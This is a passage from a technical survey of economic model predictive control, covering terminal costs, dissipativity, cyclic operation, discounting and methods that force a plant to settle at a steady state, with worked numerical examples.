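The proof that the neighbourhood shrinks to a point also relies on λ being continuous at xₛ and on the rotated optimal value varying little near xₛ, uniformly over all horizons.

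### Pricing what a plan leaves behind

For many economic costs, the controller moves the system away from the optimal steady state even when the system starts exactly there. Faulwasser and Zanon (2020) demonstrate this in *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* with a reactor that turns substance A into product B. The input u is a flow rate between 0 and 20, and the stage cost is −2ux_B + 0.5u + 0.1(u − 12)², where x_B is the concentration of B. At the optimal steady state, both concentrations are 0.5 and u is 12.

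With a horizon of one step, the controller would raise the flow from 12 to 14.5 at that state, because a faster flow increases immediate sales of B and the plan does not count the value of what remains in the tank. At the steady flow, an extra unit of B earns 24 in its first step, and 12 per cent of what remains leaves the tank in each step, so in the long run the unit earns 24/0.12 = 200. An extra unit of A is worth 100, because half of it turns into B and the rest washes out.

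Longer horizons reduce the error but do not remove it. At the steady flow, the extra unit of B is worth 144 in a ten-step plan and about 184 in a twenty-step plan. Stock has zero value at the end of the plan, and each earlier value follows from the next by a linear rule, so the values approach 200 but never reach it.

The remedy is to add a terminal cost that credits the plan for its final stock at these prices, here −100x_A − 200x_B. The prices are the Lagrange multipliers p from the steady-state calculation, so the general form is F(x) = −p·x. The engineer doesn't need to know the storage function λ. Control theorists call this gradient correction, because the slope of F cancels the slope of λ at the steady state. In the one-step problem, the credit exactly offsets the gain from faster flow, and the controller keeps u at 12. Faulwasser and Zanon compared three designs numerically.

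| Design | Shortest horizon that works | Final distance from the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan ends at the steady state | 7 | 0 |
| No terminal cost or constraint | 1 | below 0.076e^(−0.29N) |
| Terminal cost −p·x | 1 | 0 |

The first design needs a horizon of seven steps because some starting states cannot reach the steady state sooner. The second works with a horizon of one step, but only in the sense of practical stability.

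In *Economic MPC without terminal constraints*, Zanon (2018) proves that the uncorrected controller cannot stabilise the optimal steady state when the cost has a nonzero slope there and the problem satisfies a regularity condition. Its average cost is then higher than a tracking controller's, even though only the uncorrected controller minimises the economic cost directly. Faulwasser and Zanon describe an exception in some problems where the cost has no curvature in the input. In these problems, sufficiently long plans reach the steady state exactly, and the controller then settles without a correction.

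Gradient correction accounts only for slopes. The theorem behind it also assumes that the controller stabilises a linear-quadratic approximation of the problem near the steady state. In the doubling system, λ(x) = −x² has zero slope at 0, so p is zero and the correction adds nothing, leaving the necessary curvature missing.

### When the storage function has no lower bound

Without limits on its state, the doubling system diverges for every horizon, as before, because the optimal plan applies no input. The rotated cost of this plan over N steps is (4^N − 1)x², which by itself would penalise the divergence. But the objective also includes λ at the end point, which is −4^N x² and more than cancels the rotated cost. The derivation of the turnpike bound also fails, because λ is unbounded below and R is infinite. The results above therefore require a storage function that is bounded below.

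A system is called strictly pre-dissipative if it satisfies the strict inequality with a storage function that may lack a lower bound. Limiting the state restores the bound, but wider limits can move the resting point farther from 0. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2026) shows this in simulations of the doubling system with a five-step horizon, where the limits were widened from ±1 to ±2 and then ±3. An engineer who wants a larger operating range must accept a larger error or more computation.

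They propose a terminal cost instead. Let F(x) = 0.1x², with no limits on the state. To find the first input, work backwards from the end of the plan. If the cost from the next state onwards is P(x+)², the controller minimises u² + P(2x + u)². The solution is u = −2Px/(1 + P), which gives

x+ = 2x/(1 + P)

and a total cost of 4P/(1 + P) times x². That coefficient is the value of P for a plan one step longer. Starting from P = 0.1, the calculation gives the following closed loops.

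| Horizon | P | Factor multiplying the state at each step | State after ten steps from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 395 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.47 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.65 | 0.014 |

The doubling system diverges with a horizon of one or two steps and settles slowly with a horizon of three. In the switching example at ω = 2.5, adding a third step was destabilising because it let the controller find a profitable cycle. The doubling system has no such cycle, and each additional step raises the cost of inaction, since leaving the state alone for N steps incurs a terminal cost of 0.1 × 4^N x².

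For a terminal cost ax², the same calculation shows that the controller settles when a × 4^N is greater than 6 − 2a. Any positive a therefore works if the horizon is long enough. The horizon must be at least seven steps for a = 0.001 and twelve for a = 0.000001. With a = 0, no horizon is long enough. A controller with a tracking cost can settle without a terminal cost. The background section's controller, with stage cost x² + u² and no terminal cost, diverged with a one-step horizon, but it holds the state constant with two steps and halves it at each step with three.

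Grüne and Zanon's theorems generalise this example to nonlinear systems. If F + λ is bounded below, the steady state is practically stable. If F + λ is zero at the steady state and nonnegative everywhere, the steady state can be asymptotically stable in the full sense. Both results require a sufficiently long horizon and a bound on the cost of steering the system to the steady state, and the second requires a stricter form of that bound. In the doubling system, −cx² is a strict storage function for every small positive c, so for any a > 0, choosing such a c no larger than a makes F + λ nonnegative.

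To see the reason for the condition, suppose the system starts at the steady state xₛ, and let the storage function λ(x) be the least excess cost of getting from xₛ to x. If F(x) < −λ(x) for some x, the terminal cost at x is negative enough to outweigh the excess cost of getting there, so a plan that leaves the steady state has a lower total cost than one that stays. Grüne and Zanon therefore conjecture that F must be at least −λ for this choice of λ, but they do not prove it for nonlinear systems.

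A nonlinear example shows the separate effects of slope and curvature. The dynamics are x+ = 2x + x³ + 1 + u, the stage cost is u², and the best steady state is near x = −0.68. One storage function is −x² − 1.36x.

- With no terminal cost, the state diverges.
- With F(x) = 2x², the sum F + λ has a lower bound but the wrong slope at the steady state. The closed loop stops a short distance away, and the distance is smaller for a horizon of five than for three.
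- With F(x) = x² + 1.36x, the sum is zero everywhere, and the closed loop converges to the steady state with a horizon of only three.

An engineer who does not know λ can combine the gradient correction with a quadratic penalty on the distance from xₛ and increase the penalty until simulations settle. In linear-quadratic problems, a large enough penalty always works. A penalty that is barely large enough may require a much longer horizon. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative receding horizon linear quadratic control by terminal costs* (Zanon and Grüne, 2026) illustrates this with the doubling system and stage cost x² + u². In this example, the terminal weight can be negative but must be above 2 − √5, or about −0.236. A weight only 0.00000001 above that threshold requires a horizon of at least eleven steps.

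### When the best behaviour is a cycle

For a cycle, a longer horizon may not help at all. The proof of practical stability inserts an extra step while the plan is near the steady state, where one more step makes almost no difference. On a cycle, a one-step pause puts everything after it out of phase. Waiting at the start can therefore reduce a plan's total cost by making it end at a low-cost point of the cycle, and this reduction does not shrink as the horizon grows.

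In the earlier example, where the cycle steps cost 0 and 1.5, waiting costs 0.5 less than entering at once, whether the horizon is 3 or 101 steps.

The failure also occurs in systems with continuous states, unlike that three-state example. *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) describes the system x+ = −x + u with stage cost x³, where x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.1 and 0.1. The best cycle alternates between −1 and 0.9, at an average cost of about −0.136. Starting from 0.05, the controller stays at 0.05 for every odd horizon of nine or more steps, and alternates between 0.05 and −0.15 for every even horizon of ten or more. The average cost is 0.0001 for the odd horizons and −0.0016 for the even ones, so the controller misses nearly all of the possible gain.

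Applying a whole cycle of inputs before replanning avoids this problem, but the engineer must know the length of the best cycle. *Linearly discounted economic MPC* instead multiplies the cost of step k, counting from zero, by (N − k)/N, so the weights fall linearly from 1 to 1/N. The weights only make the end of the plan matter less, and the aim is still to minimise the undiscounted long-run average cost.

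With a horizon of three in the three-state example, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Entering at once costs 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, while waiting first costs 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67, so the controller enters. With a horizon of 101, entering at once costs about 0.25 less than waiting. Geometric weights, which shrink by a constant factor per step, would fall too fast. Their sum stays finite however long the horizon, so the rewards of a good cycle might never outweigh the cost of reaching it.

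The guarantee resembles the one for steady states. If the system is strictly dissipative with respect to the best cycle, can reach it, and is controllable near it, the gap between the average cost and the optimum tends to zero as the horizon N grows. If the storage function is also continuous, the cycle is practically stable. The proof relies on a weaker turnpike property. Because late steps carry little weight, the number of steps away from the cycle can grow, but at most in proportion to √N, so their share of the plan still tends to zero.

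*Linearly discounted economic MPC* also tests the method on an oscillator with two state variables, where the best cycle has six steps. If the system starts at a certain equilibrium, an undiscounted controller with a horizon of 15, 21, 27 and so on never moves it away. The discounted controller achieves the best average cost for every horizon of 15 or more.

Linear weights can require a much longer horizon when the best behaviour is a steady state. In a standard model of economic growth, where the controller divides output between consumption and capital, an undiscounted controller comes within 10⁻¹⁰ of the best average cost with a horizon of 11 steps. Schwenkel and colleagues found that the linearly discounted controller needs about 60,000. They prove the same qualitative guarantee for a wide class of weights, and get better results by leaving the first half of the horizon undiscounted and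 letting the weights fall linearly to zero over the second half. With these weights, the controller needs only 17 steps in the growth model. In the example with cost x³, it finds the best cycle with any horizon of at least seven steps, compared with 11 for purely linear weights.

The weights must keep the same overall shape as the horizon grows. Schwenkel and colleagues show that if the weights decrease only every second step, so that successive steps share a weight in pairs, the controller in the three-state example waits forever at every horizon. Because the weights within each pair are equal, the later costs of the two plans cancel, and the comparison always gives the same result as it would for an odd horizon.

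## Adding stability by design, and what it costs

If a system is strictly dissipative, an engineer needs at most a suitable terminal condition or a longer horizon to make an economic controller settle. If a cycle is cheaper than the best steady state, these measures may not be enough. To make the plant settle at a steady state, the engineer must then change the cost the controller minimises or restrict the plans it may choose, and either change gives up some profit.

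The loss is easy to calculate in the switching example with ω = 0. The stage cost is 2xu − u², which is 0 when the system rests at 0 and −3 at every step when it alternates between 1 and −1. Except where noted, plans below have two steps and must end at 0.

### Penalising distance from the steady state

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the stage cost that is zero at the best steady state and grows with distance from it. This raises the cost of a cycle but not of the steady state. A large enough penalty can make the system strictly dissipative, and the stability theorem then applies.

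Faulwasser and colleagues tried this on the reactor that does not settle. They changed the cost from −x₂ to −x₂ + 0.5(u − 0.1491)², where 0.1491 is the input at the best steady state, and kept the horizon and the terminal constraint. The closed loop then converged to the steady state. The penalty is large compared with the gain from cycling. Holding the input at its upper limit of 0.449 adds 0.045 to the cost rate, whereas the best cycle lowers the average cost by only 0.011.

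Settling gives up the cycle's gain of about 13 per cent, although the unpenalised controller might not have achieved all of it with its short horizon.

The engineer still has to choose the weight. In the switching example, ωu² is a penalty of this kind, and any ω above 3 guarantees that the system settles for every horizon. There is no such formula for a nonlinear reactor, and proving that the penalised system is dissipative may be as hard as the original problem. In the reactor run, a weight of 0.5 was enough from one starting state, but a smaller one might also have worked.

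Too large a weight reduces the savings made on the way to the steady state. Starting from 1, the switching controller saves 0.88 in total with ω = 4 but only 0.24 with ω = 10, because the larger weight makes it move more gradually.

### When the cost does not depend on the state

A penalty can add almost nothing to the economic cost if many steady states share the lowest cost. This happens when the stage cost depends only on the input, as with pumping energy in a water network. Arastou and colleagues prove that the closed loop converges to the set of these lowest-cost steady states. They let each plan end anywhere in the set, and assume a strictly convex cost, bounded convex constraints and strict dissipativity with respect to the set. The cost then converges to the lowest steady-state cost. Their proof does not establish stability, so a system that starts near the set may first move away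 from it. They consider this acceptable in practice because the constraints keep the state within its limits.

An operator who prefers one particular state can add a small penalty ε|x|² to the economic cost. Let R be the largest value of |x|² that the constraints allow. The penalty on the original optimum is at most εR, so the new optimum's economic cost exceeds the original's by at most εR. The operator can therefore choose an acceptable loss first and calculate ε from it. If the modified problem is strictly dissipative and every plan ends at that problem's unique best steady state, that state is asymptotically stable.

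In the system x+ = x + u with stage cost u², the terminal constraint is enough by itself to ensure stability. If plans of N steps must end at 0, the optimal plan divides the move into N equal steps. The controller replans after each step, so it covers 1/N of the remaining distance each time.

Arastou and colleagues tested the penalty on a model of the Richmond water network in Yorkshire, which has six tanks and six pumps. They treated each day as one step because demand and electricity prices repeat every 24 hours. This turns a daily schedule into a steady state. The tanks started at their lowest permitted levels. Without the penalty, the controller settled on the optimal schedule with the lowest tank levels, because reaching higher levels would have needed more pumping at the start.

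With ε of about 0.001, it raised the water levels until they varied around the middle of the tanks. The best daily cost rose by 0.002 per cent, from 1925.56 to 1925.60. The main expense was the extra pumping in the first days, which gave the network a reserve of water that has no value in the original cost.

### Requiring a Lyapunov function to fall

In chemical plants, safety may require the state to stay within a known region, regardless of the economics. Heidarinejad, Christofides and co-workers proposed a controller for this purpose in 2012. The engineer must supply a second controller h known to stabilise the plant, and a Lyapunov function W that proves it. The economic controller still minimises the original cost, but W restricts the allowed inputs in one of two ways.

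- Until a time that the operator sets, every predicted state must stay in the region where W is at most some level ρ. Inside this region the controller may move the plant as it likes. If the plant is outside, the next state must have a value of W at least as low as h would have achieved.
- After that time, W must fall at least as much as it would under h at every step, so the state converges to the steady state.

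A permitted input always exists, because h itself satisfies the condition. The operator can also set the time to infinity, so that the plant enters the region but never has to settle.

In the switching example with h(x) = x/2, W(x) = x² and no terminal constraint, the next state can be at most half as large as the present one when W must fall. The lowest-cost permitted choice is −x/2, so the state changes sign and halves in size at every step. When W only has to stay at or below 0.25, the state alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. These swings are half as large as the original ones and save 0.75 per step, a quarter of the original saving.

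The method needs a Lyapunov function W in advance, and one may be known only near the steady state. The choice of W also affects the economic cost, because it determines which paths the controller can take. In the original continuous-time version, the controller checks only at sampling instants that W is decreasing, so the state may stop a short distance from its target.

### Requiring a tracking cost to fall

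Zavala's 2015 method computes a substitute for W. At each step, the controller first solves an ordinary tracking problem, which gives the lowest tracking cost V attainable from the present state. It then minimises the economic cost over all plans whose tracking cost is at most

(1 − σ)V + σJ

Here J is the tracking cost of the plan chosen one step earlier, and the engineer sets σ between 0 and 1. The shifted plan from the tracking proof shows that V is below J by at least the tracking cost of the step just taken. The limit is therefore also below J, and the tracking cost of successive plans falls to zero. The controller must follow the best tracking plan when σ = 0 and has much more freedom when σ is close to 1.

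Faulwasser and colleagues applied the method to the reactor that does not settle, using the squared distance of the state and input from their steady values as the tracking cost. The reactor converged faster with σ = 0.5 than with σ = 0.9. With σ = 0.99, it behaved similarly to the reactor under the unmodified controller over the 10 time units they plotted. The method also requires solving two optimisation problems at every step.

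Zavala claimed that the steady state is asymptotically stable, but Faulwasser and colleagues doubt this because there is no earlier plan at the first step to limit the tracking cost. The switching example supports their objection. When the state starts at 0, or arbitrarily close to it, the controller first moves it to 1 or −1, and the limit begins to bring it back only after that. The system converges, but the steady state is not stable. One could fix this by limiting the first plan's tracking cost to a fixed multiple of V.

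### Limiting long-run averages

Some plants have limits on averages, such as a reactor's average use of raw material. The controller can enforce such a limit by keeping the total excess over the permitted average, counting both past use and the use its plan predicts, below a fixed allowance. The allowance divided by the number of steps shrinks towards zero over time, so the long-run average satisfies the limit.

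An average constraint can also force a system to settle if it requires the average distance from the steady state, |x − xₛ| + |u − uₛ|, to be zero. The proof adds μ times this distance to the supply rate, where μ is a fixed weight. In the switching example, the distance is |x| + |u|, and the stage cost is never below −1.5 times that distance. With μ = 2, the stage cost plus the weighted distance is positive everywhere except at 0, so the system is strictly dissipative in this relaxed sense, even with λ = 0.

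This proves convergence but not stability. Suppose the allowance is 20 and the system starts at 0. The controller moves the state to 1, makes nine full swings between 1 and −1, then returns it to 0 and keeps it there, saving 28 in total. A smaller allowance shortens the excursion. An allowance of zero would prevent it, but would also leave the controller with no feasible plan from any other starting state.

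When the limit is real, the excursion may be welcome. Faulwasser and colleagues give the example x+ = xu with stage cost (x − 3)² + u², where the average of 2x + u may not exceed 5. The best steady state is x = 2 with the limit, at a cost of 2, and x = 3 without it, at a cost of 1. Starting from x = 2, the controller moves the state to 3, keeps it there while the allowance lasts, and then returns it to 2. Each step at 3 exceeds the limit by 2, so an allowance of 20 lasts for about 10 steps and one of 80 for about 40.

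An engineer can prevent long excursions by applying the limit to every window of, say, 24 steps. But Arastou and colleagues note that windowed limits can leave the controller with no feasible plan, and that using averages to force convergence can considerably worsen performance before the system converges.

### Letting the controller adjust the storage function

*Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* imposes the dissipation inequality only on the steps the controller plans, and lets the controller change the storage function as it goes. The function has adjustable coefficients θ, which must stay within fixed limits. For each planned step, the controller chooses the next input u and the next coefficients θ+ so that

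λ(θ+, x+) − λ(θ, x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − ρ(x − xₛ)

The margin ρ is positive away from the steady state. Each plan starts with the coefficients that the previous plan chose for that moment. Because θ is bounded, λ cannot fall forever, so the savings must end. The method still assumes that suitable inputs and coefficients exist for every state, including those in the terminal region.

If λ in the switching example is just an adjustable constant between −5 and 5, every full swing lowers it by at least 3, so the controller can make at most three swings. In the paper's own example, the linear system that oscillates with a period of four steps, the constant term in λ similarly falls until it reaches its lower limit, and then the oscillation has to die out. Wider limits on the coefficients or a smaller margin delay convergence and increase the profit earned in the meantime.

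Stability also requires λ to be zero at the steady state for every permitted θ. If we add up the inequality along a plan that starts and ends there, λ is zero at both ends, so leaving the steady state cannot lower the plan's total cost. In simulations that started at the steady state, the system left it and oscillated when the constant term was free, but stayed there when that term was fixed at zero. A limit on average distance does not prevent the system from leaving.

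### A guarantee on the average without stability

Even without any of these remedies, a controller whose plans end at the best steady state has a long-run average cost of at most ℓ(xₛ,uₛ), by the shifted-plan argument in the background section. Angeli and colleagues proved this for plans that end exactly at the steady state, and Amrit and co-workers extended it to terminal regions. The proof needs an exact model, a feasible first plan and a stage cost that is bounded below, but not dissipativity or a long horizon. The same argument limits temporary losses, because over T steps the total cost can exceed Tℓ(xₛ,uₛ) by at most V(x(0)) − V(x(T)). In the switching example V(x) = −1 − 2|x|, so the controller's total cost can exceed that of resting at 0 by at most 2.

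A controller can thus have a performance guarantee without a stability guarantee. The reactor with cost −x₂ may never settle, but its average output of the product will be at least 0.0846. If the system is dissipative, no improvement on that figure is possible, so the average cost equals the steady-state cost.

Penalising distance from the steady state preserves the guarantee on average economic cost. The penalty is zero at the steady state, so the average penalised cost is still at most ℓ(xₛ,uₛ). The actual cost never exceeds the penalised cost, so its average is also at most ℓ(xₛ,uₛ).

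The best steady state may be too far away to reach within the horizon, or it may move when prices change. Each plan can then end at any steady state that costs no more than the one where the previous plan ended. The average cost is at most the limit of these end-point costs, but that limit may be the cost of a poor steady state. Giving the end-point cost more weight in the objective helps to prevent this.

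The same idea can fail for cycles. Köhler and colleagues explain that a controller that selects a new cycle at every step may carry out only the first step of each, and its average performance can be arbitrarily worse than that of any cycle it selected. They restore the guarantee with a terminal cost that gives the steps of the cycle linearly decreasing weights.

### Disturbances

Real plants do not follow their models exactly, so if plans must end at a single point, even a tiny disturbance can leave the controller without a feasible plan. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) shows how to avoid this without requiring the plant to settle.

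The terminal region is a set in which a local controller makes a Lyapunov function decrease, so planned end points move inwards and leave some room for error. A separate terminal cost accounts for the economics. Apart from the terminal constraint, limits on the state are soft, so the controller may exceed them but incurs a penalty. If the dynamics and costs are continuous and the set of feasible states is bounded, the controller always has a feasible plan for disturbances below some positive size. The controller's average cost exceeds ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) by at most an amount that shrinks to zero with the size of the disturbances. McAllister notes that this bound is usually too conservative to serve as a numerical estimate.

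The test case is a stirred tank that turns substance A into product B. The best steady flow is 4. Without a penalty for departing from that flow, the controller varies it in what looks like a cycle. Adding a penalty of 0.1(flow − 4)² makes the tank settle. McAllister simulated both controllers under 30 sequences of disturbances that changed the feed concentration by up to 20 per cent. Over long runs, the unpenalised controller had the better average economic performance.

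The terminal region in this example contains every permitted state, so the constraint never rules out a plan. The simulations therefore provide evidence about performance but do not test whether disturbances could leave the controller without a plan.

### Choosing a remedy

The switching example shows how much each remedy reduces the saving. The table gives the saving for a start at 1, relative to resting at 0.

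| Controller | Saving |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3 per step, for ever |
| W must stay below 0.25 | 0.75 per step, for ever |
| Penalty 4u² | 0.9 in total |
| W must fall as under h(x) = x/2 | 1.7 in total |
| Tracking cost must fall, σ = 0.5 | 8.4 in total |
| Tracking cost must fall, σ = 0.9 | 44 in total |
| Tracking cost must fall, σ = 0.99 | 450 in total |
| Limit on average distance, allowance 20 | 28 in total |

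Every controller that brings the system to rest has a long-run average profit of zero. Setting σ close to 1 only delays the loss of the cycle's profit. To keep part of that profit permanently, an engineer has to let the plant keep moving, for instance within a region where W is small.

The choice among controllers that make the plant settle at a steady state depends largely on whether the engineer knows a Lyapunov function. If one is known, the Lyapunov-based method is attractive. Otherwise, a penalty is the easiest to implement, while the tracking-cost method guarantees convergence without a search for the right penalty weight. If the plant must stay at the steady state once it gets there, neither a limit on average distance from that state nor the original tracking-cost method is suitable.

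The best argument for forcing the system to settle at a steady state is that someone may have to show in advance what state a hazardous plant will be in, and a bound on average cost does not show this. *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control* adds that the best unsteady operation may be irregular and hard to compute, and that the cost function can change while the controller is running, before anyone can recheck dissipativity. An adjustable storage function helps when dissipativity is uncertain, because the extra constraint need not worsen economic performance if the system turns out to be dissipative with one of the permitted storage functions.

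A penalty may be unnecessary, because even without one the constraints keep the state within its limits and the average cost is no higher than if the system stayed at rest. McAllister's result shows that small disturbances need not destroy these properties. A penalty chosen only to obtain a stability proof also discourages harmless movement. McAllister recommends a penalty when frequent changes of flow are unacceptable, and otherwise prefers the controller without one.

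The case for leaving the economic optimum alone is therefore strong when the constraints describe every dangerous state and the stage cost includes the wear that movement causes. If the only concern is that the state might swing too far, limiting the region it can move in prevents this and keeps some of the economic gain. Making the plant settle at a steady state is worth the lost economic performance when movement does harm that nobody can quantify, or when the plant's safety case depends on a single operating point.

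## What discounting future costs does to stability

The controllers so far have aimed for a low total or average cost over time. Many problems, especially in economics, give later costs less weight. They multiply the stage cost at step k by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and minimise

ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + γℓ(x(1),u(1)) + γ²ℓ(x(2),u(2)) + …

Discounting can make a stable system diverge, make a cycling system settle, or change the steady state that a system settles at. Most of the theory covers the optimal policy over an infinite horizon, because finite horizons add difficulties that Zanon and Gros, in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, leave to future work.

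### What a discount factor means

If a plant has probability 1 − γ of shutting down permanently at each step, whatever its state, it is still running at step k with probability γ^k. The discounted total cost therefore equals the expected undiscounted total cost over the plant's lifetime.

Reinhardt and colleagues use this reading to work out which discount factors make sense in engineering. A plant sampled once an hour goes through 175,200 steps in 20 years. If it has a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long, then γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 56 years. Treating the discount factor as a return on investment gives a similar value, since an interest rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999994 an hour.

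A discount factor means little without the length of the time step, because a factor of 0.9 per hour compounds to about 0.08 per day. In models of economic growth, where the factor expresses the weight given to the welfare of later generations, it is usually 0.95 or higher, according to *Strict dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control problems* (Grüne, Müller and colleagues, 2020).

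Discounting also has a purely mathematical purpose, since it keeps an infinite sum of costs finite and makes the optimal policy easier to compute. A discount factor chosen for this purpose may be far smaller than any lifetime or interest rate would justify, and then its effect on stability matters.

### Why the optimal value can rise

Let V(x) be the lowest discounted total attainable from x, and κ the policy that attains it. The total consists of the present stage cost and the discounted remainder, so V(x) = ℓ(x,κ(x)) + γV(x+). Rearranging gives

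V(x+) − V(x) = −ℓ(x,κ(x)) + (1 − γ)V(x+)

Without discounting, the last term vanishes, and V falls whenever the stage cost is positive. With discounting, V falls only if the present stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x+). The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)V(x+) is a weighted average of all later stage costs. V therefore rises whenever the present stage cost is below this average.

An example is the doubling system x+ = 2x + u with the tracking cost x² + u². The optimal value is Px², where P is the positive solution of γP² + (1 − 5γ)P = 1, and the closed loop is x+ = 2x/(1 + γP).

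| Discount factor γ | Factor multiplying the state at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 |

The system settles only if γ is greater than 1/3. At γ = 0.3, a state of 1 has a stage cost of 1.85, while the weighted average of later costs is 2.32. V therefore rises from 2.84 to 3.31 as the state moves to 1.08. Stopping the state from growing would take more effort now, and discounting shrinks the later costs this would avoid faster than they grow.

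With the stage cost u², the discount factor γ must be even larger. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) limits the state to between −1 and 1 and obtains the closed loop x+ = x/(2γ), which converges when γ is above 0.5, but more slowly the smaller γ is.

### Discounted strict dissipativity

The obvious way to adapt the dissipation inequality is to discount the storage function at the next state. Grüne, Kellett and Weller, in *On a discounted notion of strict dissipativity*, proposed this definition. A system is discounted strictly dissipative if there is a storage function λ, bounded below and with λ(xₛ) = 0, such that

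γλ(f(x,u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) − α(|x − xₛ|)

The corresponding modified cost is

L(x,u) = ℓ(x,u) − ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) + λ(x) − γλ(f(x,u))

Summing γ^k L along a path cancels the intermediate values of λ, as it did without discounting. This leaves the original discounted total, a constant, λ at the starting state, and a term γ^k λ(x(k)) that vanishes in the limit if λ is bounded. Minimising L therefore gives the same policy as minimising ℓ, and L is positive away from xₛ. Discounting adds the requirement λ(xₛ) = 0. Adding a constant to λ previously had no effect on L, but now it changes L by (1 − γ) times that constant, so L would no longer be zero at the steady state.

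This is enough to turn the economic problem into a discounted tracking problem, but such a problem need not have a stable solution, as the doubling system shows. That system's stage cost is already positive, so the inequality holds with λ = 0 for every γ, including those for which the state diverges.

The inequality gives the weaker guarantee that if the system starts exactly at xₛ, staying there is optimal and remains optimal after a small reduction in the cost of being elsewhere. For bounded states and costs, Grüne and colleagues prove that this robust optimality is equivalent to discounted strict dissipativity with a bounded storage function. They also show that if V and λ are continuous at xₛ, an optimal path that starts close enough to xₛ stays close for any chosen number of steps. The required closeness depends on that number, because a deviation at step K adds only γ^K times its cost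 to the total. An optimal path may therefore stay near xₛ for a hundred steps and eventually leave.

Stability requires a further condition, and Gaitsgory and colleagues supply one. Let W be the optimal value computed with L, and suppose that at every state W(x) is at most C times the lowest modified cost available there, with C < 1/(1 − γ). Then each step multiplies W by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is less than 1, and the steady state is asymptotically stable. A cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), so the condition requires the optimal value to be less than the discounted total of repeating the lowest present cost for ever.

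As γ approaches 1, this limit on C grows without bound, so the condition becomes easy to meet if the system can reach the steady state at a finite total cost. Suppose the stage cost is the distance from xₛ, and some inputs keep the distance after k steps below 2 × 0.5^k times its initial value. Then any γ above 2/3 is enough.

Mild discounting is usually harmless. In *On the relation between dissipativity and discounted dissipativity*, Müller and Grüne prove that if a system is strictly dissipative without discounting, with a margin in both the state and the input, then it is also discounted strictly dissipative for γ close enough to 1, possibly at a slightly different steady state. The proof needs smooth functions and regularity conditions similar to those that protect dissipativity against small changes in the constraints. Grüne and colleagues obtain practical asymptotic stability if the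 steady state also lies strictly inside the constraints and the rotated optimal value is small near it.

Gaitsgory and colleagues tested several discount factors on the Van de Vusse reactor, with time steps of about 12 seconds. At γ = 0.999, the paths looked the same as the undiscounted ones and ended within about 0.001 of the best steady state, in scaled units. At 0.9 and 0.8, they ended visibly farther away. A factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to an expected lifetime of two minutes, which is unrealistically short for a reactor.

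### A stronger pair of conditions

Zanon and Gros close the gap by adding a second inequality. To shorten the formulas, let ℓ(xₛ,uₛ) = 0. They ask for a single storage function λ, continuous at xₛ and zero there, that satisfies both

ℓ(x,u) + λ(x) − γλ(x+) ≥ α(|x − xₛ|)

ℓ(x,u) + λ(x) − λ(x+) − (1 − γ)V(x+) ≥ α(|x − xₛ|)

for every admissible x and u, with x+ = f(x,u). They call the pair strong discounted strict dissipativity. The first inequality is the discounted condition above. At γ = 1 the two coincide.

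The proof uses W = V + λ, which is the optimal value for the modified cost L. By the first inequality, L is at least α(|x − xₛ|), so W is too. Since V and λ are bounded, continuous at xₛ and zero there, W also has the upper bound that a Lyapunov function needs. For the decrease, apply the equation for V to the modified problem:

W(x+) − W(x) = −L(x,κ(x)) + (1 − γ)W(x+)

Writing out L and W on the right-hand side gives the negative of the left-hand side of the second inequality. W therefore falls by at least α(|x − xₛ|) at each step, and xₛ is asymptotically stable.

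The second inequality is ordinary strict dissipativity for a different stage cost,

ℓ(x,u) − (1 − γ)V(f(x,u))

Zanon and Gros prove that minimising this cost without discounting gives the same policy and the same optimal value as the discounted problem. Along an optimal path the new cost equals V(x) − V(x+), so the undiscounted sum reduces to V at the starting state. The extra term makes sense if γ is read as the probability that the plant survives each step. With probability 1 − γ the plant shuts down after this step and never incurs the future cost V(x+), so the new stage cost subtracts the expected saving, (1 − γ)V(x+).

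The two inequalities are harder to use than ordinary dissipativity because they involve V, so the discounted problem has to be solved before one can check whether its solution is stable. The proof needs the second inequality to hold only for the inputs that the optimal policy applies. Relaxed in this way, the inequality closely resembles the condition of Gaitsgory and colleagues. Zanon and Gros leave open whether the two inequalities are necessary for stability in general.

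### How much the tests overstate the danger

For linear systems with quadratic costs, one can compute V and compare every test with the truth. Gaitsgory and colleagues chose a system with two state variables,

x₁+ = 2x₁ + u₁ and x₂+ = x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂

with the sum of the squares of all four variables as stage cost. Zanon and Gros used the same system. The table gives the value above which γ passes each test, together with the values that the same calculations give for the one-state doubling system.

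| Test | Two-state system | Doubling system |
|---|---|---|
| Second inequality holds with λ = 0 | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| V(x) is below 1/(1 − γ) times the lowest stage cost at x | 0.846 | 0.750 |
| V falls at every step | 0.3342 | 0.333 |
| Both inequalities hold for some quadratic λ | 0.3109 | 0.333 |
| The closed loop settles | 0.3109 | 0.333 |

The first test is demanding because it covers every input, including large ones that no sensible policy would apply. The second compares V with the stage cost of applying no input, which is the lowest possible, and so ignores the control effort of the optimal policy. Replacing that lowest cost with the actual stage cost under the optimal policy gives the third test, which lowers the threshold from 0.846 to 0.3342.

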